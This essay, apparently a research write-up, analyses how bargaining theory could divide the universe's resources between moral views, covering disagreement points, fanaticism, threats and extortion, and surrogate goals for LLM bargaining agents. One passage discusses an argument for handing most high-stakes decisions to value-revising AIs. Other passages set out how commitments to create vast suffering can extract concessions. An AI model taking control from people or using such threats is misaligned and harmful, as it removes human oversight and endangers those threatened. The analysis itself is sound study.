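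He then supposes that paperclips can fit inside staples. The staple maximiser can offer to put them there in exchange for more than a third of the resources. Suppose, for example, that each unit of resources used for staples can also hold a fifth of a unit's worth of paperclips without using more resources. If we measure gains from the expected result of a fight, as Tomasik does, the Nash solution gives staples 37.5 per cent of the resources. The paperclip maximiser gets the other 62.5 per cent plus the 7.5 per cent inside the staples, for a total of 70 per cent, compared with 67 per cent from fighting.

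A guaranteed split can be worse than a gamble for an agent with increasing returns. Tomasik considers an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, whereas a 50 per cent chance of all matter would give it half in expectation. He thinks such agents are rare. If the hedonist view had this shape and the plural view were linear, with equal weights, the Nash solution would be a coin toss for the whole universe. The product of the two views' expected values is 0.25 for the coin toss and about 0.15 for the best guaranteed split.

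Even so, increasing returns on one side need not prevent a division. If one per cent of the resources fully satisfies the plural view, the quadratic hedonist view still gets 98 per cent of its maximum from the other 99 per cent, which is much better for the hedonist view than a coin toss.

People make fewer deals like these than the apparent benefits would suggest. Tomasik cites a 2008 suggestion by Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support, but knows of no organisation that arranges this. Each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, or the less effective side may not want to admit it by accepting an unequal ratio. Donors may also care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy. People with sacred values can become less willing to compromise when offered money,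 although they are more open to a concession on another sacred value. A superintelligent AI could help with estimates and enforcement, but it couldn't trade away a commitment that people refuse to put a price on.

### Which value systems fit together

Forethought calls two views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if one view's favourite use of them is mostly worthless by the other's standards. Trade can also help when the views want different resources. Some groups may want habitable rocky planets, while others may not care where they live. Groups may also differ over whether they want benefits soon or would wait billions of years, and over risks that no technology can remove.

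Such differences can benefit linear views too. Suppose half of the unit consists of stars and half of planets. The hedonist view gets 80 per cent of its value from the stars, which provide energy for computing, and the plural view gets 80 per cent of its value from the planets. Splitting both resources evenly gives each view half of its maximum. If the hedonist view gets all the stars and the plural view gets all the planets, each reaches 80 per cent.

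Forethought nevertheless expects little gain from trade between views that are linear and don't discount the future. On each view, the most efficient way to turn resources into value is probably very specific, so a compromise design is unlikely to give either view much more than it would get by keeping its own resources.

Forethought suggests that views that differ only in detail may gain the least from trade, an effect it calls the "narcissism of small differences". In another example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more to gain from trading with Claudia than with each other, because both believe that nobody can worship two gods at once. Similarly, two hedonists who disagree about the best experience would compete for the same computing hardware, while someone who wants forests might need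 little of it.

Whether this happens depends on how steeply value falls as outcomes move away from each view's ideal. If each hedonist thinks the other's favourite experience is 90 per cent as good as their own, either kind of utilitronium is an excellent hybrid, and the similarity of their views helps them. Forethought has argued that the vast majority of experiences produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones do. That would put a typical experience below the 0.5 threshold for a useful hybrid. But the two parties need only one experience that is unusually good on both views, and a superintelligent AI could search a huge range of possibilities for it. Nobody can tell whether such an experience exists without knowing what the best experiences are.

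Bargaining can also produce large gains when many people share a modest preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a hundred people each control one unit of resources, and each values a unit spent on their private project at 1 and a unit spent on the shared moral good at 0.02. Anyone acting alone would fund their private project and get 1. If all hundred units go to the shared good, each person gets 2. Bargaining doubles what everyone gets by funding something that is nobody's first choice, even though every preference is linear.

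### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's largest example of a trade, people with common-sense values bargain with a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible. The first group turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the second turns all the other accessible galaxies into its own. Both get nearly everything they want. This resembles Bostrom's preserve for humans, except that the utilitarians get something in return for the Milky Way, which avoids Haggstrom's objection that they have no reason to give it away.

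The common-sense view needs very little weight for this. If there are a hundred billion accessible galaxies of equal value, the Milky Way is one hundred-billionth of the total. A satiable view gets what it needs under Nash bargaining whenever its weight is at least that share. If weights reflected headcount, one person in eight billion would have more than enough. Forethought concludes that satisfying such easily satisfied views could use very little of the universe's resources, and that people should aim to do it.

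However, there is only one Milky Way. If supporters of thousands of common-sense views each want to decide what happens here, they face the same problem as Annie and Bob, and spare galaxies elsewhere won't solve it. A linear view also gains little from the deal if it competes with other linear views for the remaining galaxies.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post written during a visiting position at Forethought, argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophical reflection. The handoff would wait until there is good evidence that these AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. As a compromise, humans would keep full control of the solar system and "a big slice of resources", and the AIs would direct the rest towards whatever matters most morally. The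 post contends that most people's preferences don't require a large part of the universe, and that distant resources would take so long to reach that anyone who cares mainly about the near future gives up little by letting them go.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the arrangement would let humans go on making serious moral errors nearby, but considers that acceptable in exchange for good values everywhere else. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that people might be horrified by what the AIs choose to do with the rest. One possibility is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which some theories rank above a smaller, happier one.

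That possibility is a bigger problem for the deal than the post suggests. In Forethought's trade, each side knows what the other will do with its galaxies. Here, the AIs would work out their aims after taking control, so humans would be agreeing to an unknown use of nearly everything. Humans might turn out to be satiable about their own lives but not about the rest of the universe. Suppose a fifth of the value they see in the future depends on how much of the universe escapes a use they find repugnant. If they had 90 per cent of the weight and the AIs' view were linear, half of the universe would escape that use under the formula h = p/w.

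## What happens if no agreement is reached: choosing the disagreement point

The calculations so far have assumed that both views get nothing if they fail to agree, which gives an even split between two linear views with equal weights. If failure would instead leave the plural view with half of its maximum and the hedonist view with nothing, utilitronium gets 25 per cent of the universe. If failure would leave the hedonist view with 90 per cent of its maximum and the plural view with nothing, utilitronium gets 95 per cent. The weights are equal in all three cases, so whoever chooses the disagreement point has great influence over the result.

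### Real and stipulated alternatives

When the parties are people, something will happen if they fail to agree, and they can try to predict it, though they may do so badly. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two states, companies or individuals who might build or buy a single AI system to serve them both. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may prefer to get separate systems. Between states, that could lead to an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe.

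Moral theories have no such alternative because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, no obvious fact settles what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They see the task as picking a disagreement point that makes bargaining theory give satisfactory advice. When people bargain, the alternative to a deal helps explain why they accept it, but here a judgement about which deals are good helps select the alternative.

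An AI that simulates a negotiation among living people falls in between. Before anyone builds it, a group can refuse to take part and build a rival. Once the AI controls everything, if the negotiation fails, the AI does whatever its designers programmed it to do in that case, even though the people it represents are real.

When the parties are dividing the universe, the numbers chosen for the disagreement point settle much of what they disagree about. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which uses the Nash product as a model of agreement, does not treat the need to specify a disagreement point as a significant assumption, because one can simply stipulate the numbers. It lists the usual choices as zero, some extreme value or the result of a default strategy.

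### Dividing the surplus

Measure each linear view's utility as a fraction of its maximum, so that the hedonist view gets h and the plural view gets 1 − h. Let d_H and d_P be what they get if they fail to agree. The surplus is what agreement adds, 1 − d_H − d_P. Nash bargaining maximises

p·log(h − d_H) + (1 − p)·log(1 − h − d_P).

The slope is zero when

p/(h − d_H) = (1 − p)/(1 − h − d_P),

and solving for h gives

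h = d_H + p(1 − d_H − d_P).

Each view gets its disagreement payoff plus a share of the surplus equal to its weight. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the solution is the nearest available outcome, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show, so h = 0 or h = 1.

| What follows failure | d_H | d_P | h with equal weights | h with hedonist weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither view gets anything | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
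| A lottery for everything, with odds set by weight | p | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Humanity settles half the universe unaided | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Hedonists take 90 per cent and the rest goes to waste | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| A war destroys a fifth, and hedonists have a 60 per cent chance of winning the rest | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The top two rows have the same answers because in both, the views' payoffs without a deal are proportional to their weights. Whenever that is true, h = p, regardless of how large those payoffs are.

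The disagreement point matters most to views with little weight. If the hedonist view has a weight of 0.1, adding 0.10 to its disagreement payoff adds 0.09 to its share. If it has a weight of 0.9, the same improvement adds only 0.01, because the view would have got most of that 0.10 anyway. A view with little weight can therefore still get a large share if its disagreement payoff is high.

### The worst outcome for each view

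One candidate gives each view the lowest utility it would get from any available outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the anti-utopia point. It may not match any possible outcome, since the worst outcome for one view may be the best for another. It is attractive because it requires no predictions about wars or rival AIs and treats every view by the same rule. In the running example, it gives both views a utility of zero.

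The trouble is that an outcome nobody would choose can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only that of humans. He has four proposals:

| Proposal | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
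| Eradicating a disease that harms humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence. Without the rat proposal, the worst available values are 10 and 0, and the disease programme has the highest product, 5 × 9 = 45. Once someone submits the rat proposal, the worst values are −50 and 0. The product is now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease programme, so the money goes to cash. The proposal to harm rats has therefore made the outcome worse for the theory that cares about them.

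The same thing could happen with a universe. Suppose an AI could fill the universe with suffering. The hedonist view rates this outcome as far below zero as utilitronium is above it, while the plural view rates it at zero. Counting this outcome would set d_H at −1 and reduce utilitronium's share of the universe from half to none.

To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose looking for each view's worst outcome only on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat proposal and the universe of suffering. The disagreement point still favours whichever view has the mildest worst case, but this is clearly better because the worst case is now an outcome that someone might seriously defend.

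### A lottery, or a share for each

The random dictator point uses only the weights and each view's favourite outcome. It also has some appeal as a model of what would happen without trade, since each view's favourite outcome would be chosen with probability equal to that view's weight. Nobody would accept a deal they considered worse than this lottery.

The lottery leaves no surplus to divide between two linear views competing for the same resources, but in other cases it does. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with giraffes trapped in one shaft and canaries in the other. A rescuer can block one shaft and save all the animals in it, or block neither and save some of each. The rescuer is equally unsure between Peter Singer's theory, which values the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's, which values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin to decide which theory to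 follow has an expected value of 15 on Singer's theory and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so it is better than the coin toss on both theories.

When there is a surplus, the weights can count twice, because they set both the odds of the lottery and the exponents in the Nash product. For example, with 90 per cent of the weight, the plural view with logarithmic utility got 41 per cent of the universe when both disagreement payoffs were zero, but it gets 80 per cent with the random dictator point. With 10 per cent of the weight, the same change reduces its share from 1.2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. One could drop the exponents, on the grounds that the lottery already reflects the weights. With 90 per cent of the weight, the plural view would then get 52 per cent.

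Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the lottery isn't well defined when a theory has several options tied for best. This is a serious problem for satiable views. The satiable plural view needs only a hundredth of the universe, so any larger share is just as good. Suppose the weights are equal. If the plural view would take the whole universe when it wins, the lottery gives each view half of its maximum, and bargaining leads to 99 per cent utilitronium with the plural view fully satisfied. If it would take only its hundredth and leave the rest for utilitronium, the lottery gives the hedonist view 99.5 per cent of its maximum and the plural view 50 per cent. No deal improves on that for both, so the plural view gets only half of its maximum. The plural view is indifferent between taking the whole universe and taking a hundredth, but it ends up worse off if it would take only the hundredth.

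Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory avoids this problem because its disagreement point gives each view a share of the resources equal to its weight. With equal weights, the satiable plural view would own half of the universe and have all it wants. But the hedonist view would then have nothing to offer for the 49 per cent that the plural view doesn't need. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George has saved for a car and a charity asks him to give the money to prevent malaria. He leans towards a common-sense morality that permits either, but has some sympathy for Singer's view that he must give. Because the common-sense view neither gains nor loses from a deal, they consider it appropriate for George to give everything, or to give only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view. By the same reasoning, any amount of utilitronium from 50 to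 99 per cent would be acceptable.

Initial shares leave more to bargain over when spending on one view would undo spending on another. In another of their examples, a donor divides her money between a theory that favors creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Half the money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, so the effects cancel out. Both theories rate giving all the money to malaria nets above this split, though neither ranks nets first.

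### Doing nothing

The disagreement point could also be an outcome fixed independently of what the parties might agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. For an AI, doing nothing could mean leaving the world as it would have been without the AI. The argument for this is that nobody could then complain that the AI had made them worse off.

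But "doing nothing" is ambiguous. If it means freezing today's world, humans occupy one planet in a universe of a hundred billion galaxies. A linear plural view assigns that almost no value, so h is close to p. If it means letting history continue, humanity might settle half the universe without the AI's help, and with equal weights utilitronium gets 25 per cent. If humanity would settle all of it, utilitronium gets nothing, whatever the hedonist view's weight. On this second reading, the result depends on a forecast of how much humanity would settle if the AI did not act.

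Using the status quo as the disagreement point benefits anyone who likes the way things are. If someone thinks the present world is already ideal, they could only lose from a deal, so bargaining would leave the world as it is, even if everyone else found it miserable. Letting them block change might be reasonable if they only want to keep their own home, but it is harder to defend if they also want to keep everyone else's circumstances unchanged.

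### Extinction

A designer might instead assume that failure leads to an empty universe. Two arguments for this are that a race between rival AI systems could end that way, and that an empty universe seems neutral between people who want to fill it with different things. For two linear views that each value only their own use of resources, an empty universe gives both a payoff of zero, and h = p again.

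Using an empty universe as the disagreement point favours people who think that an empty universe would be good. Kaczmarek and colleagues explain that anti-natalists consider it gravely wrong to create people, even happy ones. If an anti-natalist view ranks an empty universe above every inhabited one, then every inhabited universe is worse than the disagreement point according to that view. Bargaining could not produce an inhabited universe, however little weight the view had. To avoid this, the designer would have to exclude the view or choose a different disagreement point.

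An extinction baseline also protects people who dislike utilitronium. Suppose the plural view rates an empty universe halfway between a universe of utilitronium and a universe of human flourishing. Then d_P = 0.5, and with equal weights 25 per cent of the universe becomes utilitronium. Even if the hedonist view had 99 per cent of the weight, the share would be only 49.5 per cent, because the plural view prefers an empty universe to one that is more than half utilitronium.

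Many people would probably see pure utilitronium as just another form of extinction, since on Bostrom's account everyone dies. They would gain nothing from it compared with disagreement, so the Nash product would be zero, and any deal that gives both sides something would beat it. Nash bargaining would therefore never choose pure utilitronium, even if these people had only a tiny fraction of the weight.

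That protection is weak. The result is still 99 per cent utilitronium if the plural view is satiable, and two linear views could end up with a lottery in which the winner takes everything. The rule guarantees the plural view only some prospect of a gain, which could be a small reserve for humanity or merely a chance of survival.

### A struggle for control

Tomasik measures gains from what each side could expect if it kept fighting for total control. He accepts that such bargains follow "might makes right" and sees no way around it, since a group that expects more from fighting than from a deal has no reason to accept it. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to war, on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning.

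Let q be the hedonists' chance of winning, and suppose that fighting destroys nothing. The disagreement payoffs for two linear views are q and 1 − q, which leave no surplus, so h = q. The weights then have no effect. If fighting would destroy a fraction c of the universe, the formula becomes

h = (1 − c)·q + c·p.

So power decides how to divide what would survive a war, and the weights decide how to divide what the war would destroy. Hedonists with 10 per cent of the weight and a 60 per cent chance of winning get half of the universe if war would destroy a fifth of it. If war would destroy everything, h = p, as with extinction. A more destructive war therefore makes the result depend less on who is stronger. (It also matters whether a party can make the struggle worse on purpose to improve its own terms.)

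When one person is uncertain between moral theories, the closest thing to a theory's chance of winning is the person's credence in it. Using credences as the chances of winning gives the random dictator point again.

People who fear losing everything may put little value on their chances in a struggle. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that giving everyone a say is partly a hedge against the risk that a wrong moral theory takes control and destroys all value. Supporters of the logarithmic plural view are so cautious that they would accept slightly more than a thousandth of the universe instead of an even chance of getting all of it. With equal weights, Nash bargaining would give them about nine per cent, far more than the least they would accept.

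With more than two groups, a single disagreement point based on what each would get by fighting alone leaves out the alliances that some of them could form. Tomasik notes that every group can prefer a deal to fighting, and the deal can still break down because some of them would do better by allying. Suppose three groups have equal chances of winning, but any two could certainly defeat the third. Each expects a third of the universe from fighting alone, so an equal split seems fair. Yet any two groups could exclude the third and take half each. The excluded group could then offer one of them 60 per cent to change sides, and so on.

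### How a one per cent view can take everything

Bargaining seems to give only partial protection against fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Multiplying the hedonist view's utilities by a billion doesn't change the Nash solution, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a view with very little weight can still win outright if the disagreement point is bad enough for the majority.

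Let F stand for a universe of human flourishing, U for one of utilitronium and D for disagreement. Let u_P and u_H be the plural and hedonist views' utilities. In the running example, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition for choosing U is

p/(1 − p) > [(u_P(F) − u_P(U)) / (u_P(U) − u_P(D))] × [(u_H(U) − u_H(D)) / (u_H(U) − u_H(F))].

The first fraction compares what the plural view loses by accepting utilitronium with what it gains by avoiding disagreement. The second compares the hedonist view's gain over disagreement with its gain over human flourishing.

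Suppose that, on the hedonist view, disagreement is no worse than human flourishing, so the second fraction is 1. Suppose also that, on the plural view, disagreement is k times as far below utilitronium as utilitronium is below flourishing, so the first fraction is 1/k. If the hedonist view has a weight of one per cent, the left side is 1/99, so that view gets everything if k is more than 99. The surplus formula gives the same threshold, because d_P is −k and h = p(1 + k) reaches 1 when k is 99.

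| k | Utilitronium when the hedonist view has 1 per cent of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

This might happen if failure led to a permanent tyranny in which pleasure and pain cancelled out. A strict hedonist could regard that as worth nothing, no worse than flourishing without utilitronium, while everyone else would give up almost anything to avoid it. If the hedonist also assigned the tyranny a negative value, the threshold for k would rise, for example to 198 if d_H = −1.

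Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the result is unsurprising in bargaining terms, because the majority theory is in a very weak position. They add that this won't reassure anyone who thinks a theory with one per cent credence shouldn't decide the matter. They find it unclear whether the condition is met in the real cases that make people worry about fanaticism.

A view with little weight can also get almost everything because it would do well without a deal. If hedonists with one per cent of the weight would get 90 per cent of the universe without a deal, they get 90.1 per cent with one. The frontier version of the anti-utopia point rules out both problems in the running example, since it sets both disagreement payoffs to zero.

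### Is the choice arbitrary?

Bargaining's dependence on a disagreement point may count against the approach. If nothing about the moral theories determines the point, and the choice of point can move utilitronium from 25 to 95 per cent, then the designer is making much of the decision that the bargaining was supposed to make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that none of the candidate points seems uniquely compelling.

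The usual reply is that the random dictator point is a natural choice because it depends only on the weights and on which outcome each view ranks highest, so it isn't affected by bad options that nobody would choose. This reply is fairly good for two linear views, since several other candidates lead to the same division. It is weaker when one view has diminishing returns, because the designer must then decide whether to keep the exponents, and it fails for satiable views until someone specifies how to break their ties. It is also odd to treat a lottery for the whole universe as the normal state of affairs, since many people would be horrified if it took place.

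Adding up values has the same problem. A weighted sum needs a common scale, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss versions that set it by how widely each theory's values vary across the available options. Abdullah's rat proposal can distort that scale by making everything else look unimportant to the theory that counts all sentient creatures. The remedy is again to look only at options on the Pareto frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider bargaining and weighted sums about equally good on this point.

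The designer has less freedom to choose the disagreement point when an AI will act for living people. Until someone builds the AI, each group can compare the proposed deal with what it would get by refusing. In the example of a war that destroys a fifth of the universe, hedonists with a 60 per cent chance of winning expect to get 48 per cent of the universe by fighting. If they have 10 per cent of the weight, an AI that uses the random dictator point would offer them 10 per cent, so they would have good reason to stop anyone from building it.

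## Threats and extortion between value systems

A party to a bargain can sometimes choose how bad disagreement would be for the other side. Suppose that supporters of the plural view commit themselves to filling the universe with suffering if the talks fail. Hedonists rate that outcome at −1, as far below zero as utilitronium is above it, while supporters of the plural view rate it at only −0.1. Under Nash bargaining with equal weights, the threat raises the plural view's share of the universe from 50 to 95 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for utilitronium.

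### How a threat changes the deal

Nash's original bargaining problem excluded threats by assumption. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats matter. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes Nash's procedure as having two stages. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and these threats together determine the disagreement point. The parties then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point.

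Choosing a threat is therefore a separate game. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines the payoffs of this game as the terms of the final deal, so each party picks its threat for the effect on those terms, even if it would hate to carry the threat out. Each party must bind itself to its threat in advance, because no party would want to carry out a threat harmful to itself once the threat had failed.

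Let each linear view's threat payoff be what it would get, as a fraction of its maximum, if both sides carried out their threats. With equal weights, the earlier surplus formula becomes

share = (1 + own threat payoff − other side's threat payoff) / 2.

In the opening example, the plural view's share is (1 − 0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.95 and the hedonist view's is (1 − 1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05. The shares depend only on the difference between the two threat payoffs, so a threat is worth making whenever it would hurt the other side more than the side making it.

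The power to make threats is easy to overlook, as one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples shows. Two players seem to be in identical positions, since their possible payoffs are mirror images and each can guarantee getting at least 0. But the first player has an option that leaves the second exactly one unit behind, whatever the second does. By threatening to use it, the first player gets 2 of the 3 available units instead of 1.5.

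Choosing a different bargaining rule may not help. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that when two fully informed players can transfer value to each other without loss, all the major theories of bargaining with threats give the same answer. Two views that value resources linearly can make such transfers by handing over resources, at least until one of them has everything.

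### Who gains from threats

The opening threat works because hedonists care much more about suffering than the other side does. If both sides rated a universe of suffering at −1, they would still split the universe equally despite the threat. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, most people with plural values care about suffering, so the example exaggerates their advantage.

A view that weights suffering ten times as heavily as pleasure is an even better target for threats, because the same act would leave it at −10. This kind of bargaining therefore favors views that are indifferent to a terrible outcome over views that care strongly about preventing it.

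Weights make a difference too. If the threatener has weight q, the threat costs its maker c and it costs the victim k, the threatener's share is

q + q·k − (1 − q)·c,

up to a limit of 1. With c = 0.1, the results are:

| Threatener's weight | No threat | Victim would lose 1 | Victim would lose 10 | Victim would lose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% (the threat isn't worth making) | 1.1% | 91% |
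| 0.10 | 10% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A low weight gives some protection against minor extortionists, but not when the threatened harm is large enough. Threats are therefore another way for a view with one per cent of the weight to get nearly everything.

Mutual threats don't simply cancel out either. Suppose each side can impose a loss of 1 on the other by giving up 0.1 itself. If both did so, each would end up at −1.1. With equal weights they still split the universe equally, but a view with 40 per cent of the weight gets only 18 per cent, and one with a third gets nothing. This happens because the threats create a large surplus from reaching agreement, which now spares both sides a catastrophe, and the side with more weight gets most of that surplus.

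### What happens if someone carries out a threat

In Nash's model the parties always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat. But real negotiators may misjudge each other or commit themselves to incompatible demands. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that such failures could undo much of the benefit of moral trade.

The argument starts from a difference between trades and threats. Both parties to a trade want it, and both can accept that the means of enforcing it made the world no worse. But suppose Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether he refuses and the animals suffer, or gives in and loses the resources, he will probably think the world is worse than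 it would have been without Alice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value. This could happen if the correct moral view gives bad things more weight than good things, or if some bad things take far fewer resources to produce. Suppose executed threats use one per cent of all resources, and each unit spent on them does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total value is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so about half is lost. If each unit does 99 times as much harm, nothing is left. If threats used 40 per cent of resources, most of the value would be lost even if each unit did only as much harm as a well-spent unit does good.

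The damage also depends on whether there is a limit to how good the future can be, and on how a view applies that limit. Suppose the future contains 1,000 units of good and 100 units of bad, and the limit is 100. On a view that aggregates good and bad jointly, the limit applies to the net value of 900 and reduces it to 100, so the future is still as good as it could be. On a view that aggregates them separately, the limit reduces the good to 100 before the bad is subtracted, which leaves zero. Abundance can therefore make up for executed threats on the first view but not on the second.

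Forethought's conclusions assume that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources. A "mostly great" future achieves most of the value it could have had.

| The correct moral view | Prospects for a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Limited good, joint aggregation, bad things not much weightier | Likely |
| Limited good, joint aggregation, bad things much weightier | Unlikely |
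| Limited good, separate aggregation, a limit on bad that is at least as large | Unlikely, and the total is probably zero at best |
| Limited good, separate aggregation, no limit on bad or a much larger one | Unlikely, and the total is probably negative |
| Unlimited good, bad things not much weightier | Uncertain, and plausible only if the view is unusually compatible with others |
| Unlimited good, bad things much weightier | Unlikely |

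If people could prevent such threats, Forethought would expect compromise to fall short only for linear views, such as the hedonist view in the running example. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make them and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats in depth and say that little public writing exists on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. They don't estimate how many threats people would carry out, although the table depends heavily on that number. Someone who expects almost none to be carried out could accept every step of the argument and still be optimistic about compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires significant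 sacrifices.

### Threats and refusals to cooperate

Anyone who wants to ban threats has to separate them from ordinary refusals to cooperate, which Nash's theory doesn't do. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one player can give up $1 so that the other gets $3, or can decline. In their solution, the first player gives up the $1 and the other pays them $2, so each gains $1. The first player's bargaining power comes entirely from the option to decline. The theory treats both declining to help and filling a universe with suffering as things a party might do without an agreement, though most people would call only the second extortion.

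Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a narrower definition in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, a paper on AI agents that bargain on people's behalf. They describe a threat as someone announcing that, unless they get what they want, they will do something harmful that they would otherwise have no interest in doing.

This definition helps with a case that Tomasik discusses. Some groups want to run learning algorithms that cause suffering as a side effect. Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, could give these groups stars and planets in return for using algorithms that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. The groups want the painful algorithms because they use fewer resources, so insisting on compensation before switching isn't a threat. It would be a threat if they had planned to use the painless algorithms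 all along and adopted the painful ones only to get the compensation. The two cases could involve the same computers and the same suffering, and differ only in what the groups would have done if nobody had been willing to offer them anything.

An AI would therefore have to judge what each party would have done without the bargain. People could try to pass off a threat as a sincere preference. The definition also misses groups that really value other people's suffering, perhaps as punishment, because announcing their plans would not count as a threat.

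A broader test for threats is whether the other side would be better off if the party didn't exist, as Bob would be without Alice. But this test counts too much as a threat. It would include hedonists peacefully settling half the universe, because that leaves the plural view with less than it would have without them.

### Making threats unprofitable

An AI that simulates a negotiation could forbid the delegates to make threats. This seems an easy choice, because a simulated threat matters only if the AI is prepared to carry it out. An AI that allowed such threats might have to fill the universe with suffering because a simulated negotiation had failed, an outcome neither side wants. The ban would still have to permit refusals, or the first player in Kalai and Kalai's game would have to give up $1 for nothing.

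The designers could instead fix the disagreement point before the bargaining starts. Kalai and Kalai quote a distinction by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten between variable threats, where the parties choose what will happen if they fail to agree, and fixed threats, where the situation determines it. If the disagreement point is, say, the lottery with odds set by weight, nothing the delegates announce can change it.

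Designers who fix the disagreement point don't have to define a threat, but they do have to decide what the point is and when it takes effect. If they base it on a forecast of what would happen without a deal, groups can improve their terms by preparing to do harm before anyone makes the forecast. A point based only on weights avoids this, though a group that expects to do better by fighting would still have reason to refuse a deal. Extortionists have less reason to refuse, because if carrying out the threat would leave them at −0.1, almost any share is better, unless they have already bound themselves to carry it out.

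A third option is to base the baseline on each side's real alternatives but exclude deliberate harm. It would include the hedonists' prospects of settling galaxies by themselves, but not any plan to create suffering as leverage. This would require defining deliberate harm and judging what each side would do instead. Suppose there are two equally efficient kinds of utilitronium, and supporters of the plural view find one of them much more repulsive. Hedonists who plan to build the repulsive kind in order to win concessions are making a threat, so the baseline should assume that they build the other kind. But if the repulsive kind is slightly more efficient, they have a reason to build it apart from winning concessions. War is even harder to classify, because some of the destruction is a side effect of fighting for control and some is meant to intimidate.

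Penalties are a more familiar remedy. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a regulator whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. In their generalisation of Nash's solution to many players, the power to refuse is worth 25 per cent of total output. If the regulator faces an expected penalty of half the lost output for refusing without a valid reason, the value of this power falls by three-quarters, to about 6 per cent. This remedy also requires someone to decide which reasons are valid.

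The potential victims can also commit themselves never to give in. If the extortionists believe them, they gain nothing by making the threat and lose 0.1 by carrying it out. But they might carry it out anyway. In the opening example, giving in leaves the hedonists with 0.05, while refusing leaves them with 0.5 if the threat was a bluff and −1 if it wasn't. Refusing is therefore better on average only if the chance of the worst outcome is below 30 per cent. If that outcome were −10, giving in would leave them with nothing, but the chance would still have to be below about 5 per cent. The policy would therefore be hardest to stick to for people whose views are most vulnerable to threats.

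It is also unclear which demands a party should refuse. A party that treats every unwelcome demand as extortion is making a demand of its own. If both sides commit to accepting no less than 60 per cent of the total, they can't reach a deal, even though each may feel that it is only defending itself.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

Another approach is to try to limit the damage from threats that fail. Oesterheld and colleagues study surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless. Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

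Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice any worse off, so she has no reason to object. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether her demand is fair. But Alice has to believe that the agent really cares equally about both threats. Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on 101 scenarios and found that describing the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. Fine-tuning worked about as well as a three-step procedure in which the model detects a threat against the surrogate goal, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a current one would do this.

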